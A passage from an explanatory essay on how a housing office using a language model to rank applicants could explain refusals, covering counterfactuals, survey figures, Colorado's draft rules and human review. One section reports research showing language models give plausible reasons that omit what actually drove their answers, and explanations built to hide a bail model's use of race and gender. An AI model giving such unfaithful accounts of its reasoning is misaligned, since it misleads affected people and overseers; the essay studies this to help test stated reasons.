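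She can see at once that the program has confused her with her son, and she can send the office her landlord's letter with the date. A vaguer list would hide the mistake. Colorado's August draft accepts "health condition information" as a specific reason, but an applicant who read that phrase would probably assume the office had taken the asthma into account.

A *counterfactual* explanation describes a change that would have altered the result:

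> If the program had recorded that your son has asthma, your number would have been about 78, and an officer would have opened your file in November.

Now she knows that the mistake kept officers from reading her file, which is a much stronger complaint than a wrong line in a summary. To write this sentence, the office has to correct the line and score the application again, perhaps ten times, because a language model's scores vary. If the ten results run from 74 to 82, all are above the cut-off of 71 and the office can make the statement. If they run from 66 to 80, some fall below the cut-off, and the office should tell her that the correction might have been enough.

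A counterfactual can also be true but useless, such as "if you had three more children, your number would have been 75". The office should choose facts that it recorded wrongly or that she could document. It also can't promise that 78 will be enough in December, because the cut-off depends on who else applies. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020), by Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan, warns that changing one fact may change another. For example, a borrower who takes a better-paid job will have spent less time with her current employer, and the lender may count that against her.

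The office could instead describe the general logic:

> The program sends your written answers and any doctor's letter to a language model, which checks them for health problems, overcrowding and the risk of losing a home. It does not use your wage slips or how long you have waited. Our officers open applications in the order of the numbers it produces.

This does not help her find the error about her son, but it lets her ask why the program ignores waiting time. It also gives a tenants' association grounds to argue that the city's rules never authorised the ranking.

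| Explanation | What she can do with it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Main reasons | Correct a fact, send missing evidence | Whether the correction would have changed the result |
| Counterfactual | Show that a mistake mattered, decide whether to ask for a review | Other mistakes, next month's cut-off |
| General logic | Object to the criteria or the legal basis | What the program recorded about her |

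The refusal letter should include the main reasons for the decision and, where the office has found a mistake or a gap, what would have changed the outcome. The system's general logic can go behind a link, since the tenants' association will use it more than the applicant will.

### How many people use their rights

The Dutch authority commissioned an online survey in April 2025 from the research firm Invior. According to PPC Land, Invior invited 10,000 members of a citizens' panel, and 1,480 completed the survey. Of these, 89% knew they could ask what an organisation does with their data, but 37% did not know of their right to human intervention in an automated decision.

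Actual awareness may be below 63%, the share who recognised the real right. Invior also included an invented right "not to be treated by a computer", and 37% believed it existed. Some respondents evidently accepted any right that sounded plausible, so the 63% probably include some who guessed. People who volunteer for a panel and answer questions about algorithms may also know more than most.

In the survey, 19% of people said an organisation had at some point made an unfavourable decision about them that it couldn't explain. Of that group, 44% complained to the organisation, 5% went to the authority and 39% complained to nobody. Among those who complained to nobody, 31% didn't know they could and 27% didn't know where or how. These last two figures are based on only about 110 people. PPC Land calls the decisions automated, but the survey question, as reported, did not mention software.

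Invior also described a situation like Jason's. Only 36% of respondents thought an algorithm was probably the cause, compared with 87% for advertisements that follow someone from site to site. Few refused applicants would therefore think to ask for their data. A right that depends on a request will mostly help people who already suspect something, so the office should put the explanation in the refusal letter, as Colorado requires after an unfavourable decision.

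Official appeal figures rarely separate out the decisions that involved AI. For example, private insurers in the US Medicare Advantage programme must report how often they refuse to approve treatment in advance, but nobody reports how many of those refusals came from software. KFF, a health-policy research organisation, found that these insurers refused 3.2 million requests in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed against 11.7% of the refusals, and insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of those they reconsidered.

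People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the share of all refusals that were mistakes is probably lower than four fifths. But if only a quarter of the people who did not appeal would have won, that would be about 700,000 refusals, more than twice the roughly 300,000 that appeals reversed.

A low reversal rate is hard to interpret. The housing office changed 4 results after 31 complaints (13%), but this doesn't show that the ranking is sound, because nobody checked the summaries in the other cases.

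### Whether explanations expose mistakes and discrimination

Most experiments test people who use a model's advice, not people harmed by a decision, so their results may apply better to the housing officer than to the applicant. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, reports experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a model. Participants who saw a simple model and its workings were better at predicting what it would do, but worse at noticing its large mistakes. The researchers suggest that the extra detail overloaded them.

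Unlike those participants, an applicant knows the facts of her own case, so she can spot the wrong line about asthma without evaluating the model. This knowledge gives her no advantage when every fact in the explanation is correct but the model gives one of them too much weight.

An explanation can fail to reveal discrimination. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Navita Goyal and colleagues, 2024) compared models that used a protected characteristic directly with models that used a *proxy*, a feature correlated with it. Explanations helped people notice direct bias but not proxy bias, and tended to make them agree more with the biased model in both cases. People did better with the proxy when the researchers also told them how it was related to the protected group. Similarly, an applicant who reads that her score was low because of "brief written answers"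 would need to know that people writing in a second language give shorter answers to recognize possible discrimination.

Even then, her explanation could not show that the software treats second-language families worse. In the earlier example of 40 urgent families, the software missed 12, most of whom wrote in a second language. If each of the 12 received a letter accurately describing a fact the software overlooked, each would see what looks like an isolated error. The office can compare all 40 results in its records. An association could gather letters from its members, but mostly from people who had lost.

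Colorado's August draft would let deployers add overall figures to an explanation, such as the five most common outputs and the share of people who received each, but would not require it. Figures for the whole list would not reveal a gap between groups, so the letter could instead link to the error rates for each group in the city's register.

### Explanations that mislead

An explanation can be wrong even if nobody intends to deceive. The housing office could most easily get reasons for a score by asking the language model, which will always produce some. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models example questions whose right answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A for new questions and justified the choice with plausible arguments that left out the pattern. Language models have improved since, but a fluent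 reason is still weak evidence of what produced the score.

Deployers and suppliers can also use explanations to mislead people on purpose. In *"How do I fool you?"* (2020), Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani built a model for bail decisions that used race and gender. They wrote explanations that closely matched its outputs but cited related features instead. The explanations persuaded people with legal knowledge to trust a model they would otherwise have rejected.

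The remedy is to test the stated reason. If the letter gives the missing leaving date as a reason, the office can add a date to a copy of the file and score it again several times. If the score stays near 43, the reason is false. An auditor could repeat the test on a random sample of 100 letters a year and publish the share that failed. The test won't reveal reasons left out of the letters, so the auditor should also change facts that ought not to matter, such as the applicant's name or the language of her answers.

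### When the office cannot explain its supplier's system

In the SCHUFA judgment, the CJEU treated the credit score itself as a decision, because the lender may lack the information needed to explain it. Colorado's August draft instead holds the deployer responsible, even if the supplier caused the problem. Suppliers must also include, as appropriate, instructions for finding the main factors behind an individual output. A supplier that withholds something as a trade secret must cite its legal authority for doing so and still provide enough information in another form.

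The draft is harsh on small offices, but a more lenient rule would reward suppliers for withholding information from their customers. An office that can't get the information can still comply by no longer using the output for decisions about people.

Delay can also make a decision impossible to explain. If the model developer retires the November version before the applicant asks for an explanation, the office can only score her file with a newer model, so it would be explaining a different score. The Colorado General Assembly requires deployers to keep compliance records, such as version identifiers, for three years, but nobody can rerun a retired model from its version number. The office should produce and store the explanation when it makes the decision. It could test a few likely changes to each refused applicant's file overnight, before next month's list opens.

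### Human review that only confirms the output

A person who asks for human review may get a reviewer who just agrees with the system's output. Organisations that the Dutch authority consulted in 2025 on meaningful human intervention described trouble with *automation bias*, the tendency of reviewers to defer to a system's output. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal treated Uber's decisions to deactivate drivers' accounts as automated. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their part was little more than symbolic.

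Colorado's statute tries to prevent this by defining what counts as review. The reviewer must be trained, have authority to change the decision, consider the available primary evidence, understand the main factors behind the output, and not default to that output. Crenshaw argues that the draft rules go beyond the statute, which Crenshaw describes as requiring only a trained person with the power to override. That description omits the statute's requirements to consider the evidence and not default to the output.

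The August draft adds that the reviewer should, whenever feasible, be someone who did not make the original decision and does not work under the person who did. No automated system may help with the review. The response must give reasons specific to the evidence, and the deployer must record who reviewed the decision and why they reached their conclusion.

The draft also asks reviewers to choose the right kind of review. Its example is a tenant whose landlord declines to renew a lease because software predicts missed rent. In one version, the software counted rule violations even though the landlord had already cleared the tenant of them. The software never had that information, so checking it would not help, and the reviewer has to read the tenant's evidence. In the other, the tenant's record is spotless and the data are correct, so the reviewer should examine the software itself and, if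 nobody can fix it, decide the case again from scratch.

The housing applicant's case resembles the first version, because the doctor's letter contains the right information and an officer can read it. The statute doesn't let her demand a correction of the score of 43, because scores are exempt. But the statement that she has asthma is a factual error. Under the draft, once the office corrects that error, she can ask it to make the whole decision again with the right facts.

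She could win her review and still not get a flat, because the draft allows 45 days for a review, and by then the office will have let the November flats and probably the December ones too. The draft calls for the deployer to suspend the unfavourable outcome during the review "where possible", but the office can't hold forty flats empty for everyone who might object. It could set aside two flats a month for people whose reviews succeed, or promise them the next suitable one.

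The workload of reviewing refusals seems manageable. If 3,000 families are waiting, 2,960 are refused in a month and 2% of those ask for a review, an officer who spends half an hour on each review needs about 30 hours. The draft presumes that review is commercially reasonable when the harm is a severe and irreversible denial of a basic need, and its lease example treats housing as a basic need. A deployer could rebut the presumption by showing that a review is technically or financially impossible or could not change the result.

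Better instructions for reviewers may not be enough. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 such policies and concluded that people generally can't do what the policies expect. He proposes that agencies should have to show, before adopting a system, that it is suitable for the decision and that the planned oversight works.

The housing office could test its reviewers with little effort by having a colleague mix 20 old files, whose summaries contain known mistakes, into the real requests each quarter. If a reviewer catches 18, the office has some reason to trust her confirmations. If she catches 5, the office has to retrain her, give her more time per file, or take the summary off her screen so that she starts with the doctor's letter.
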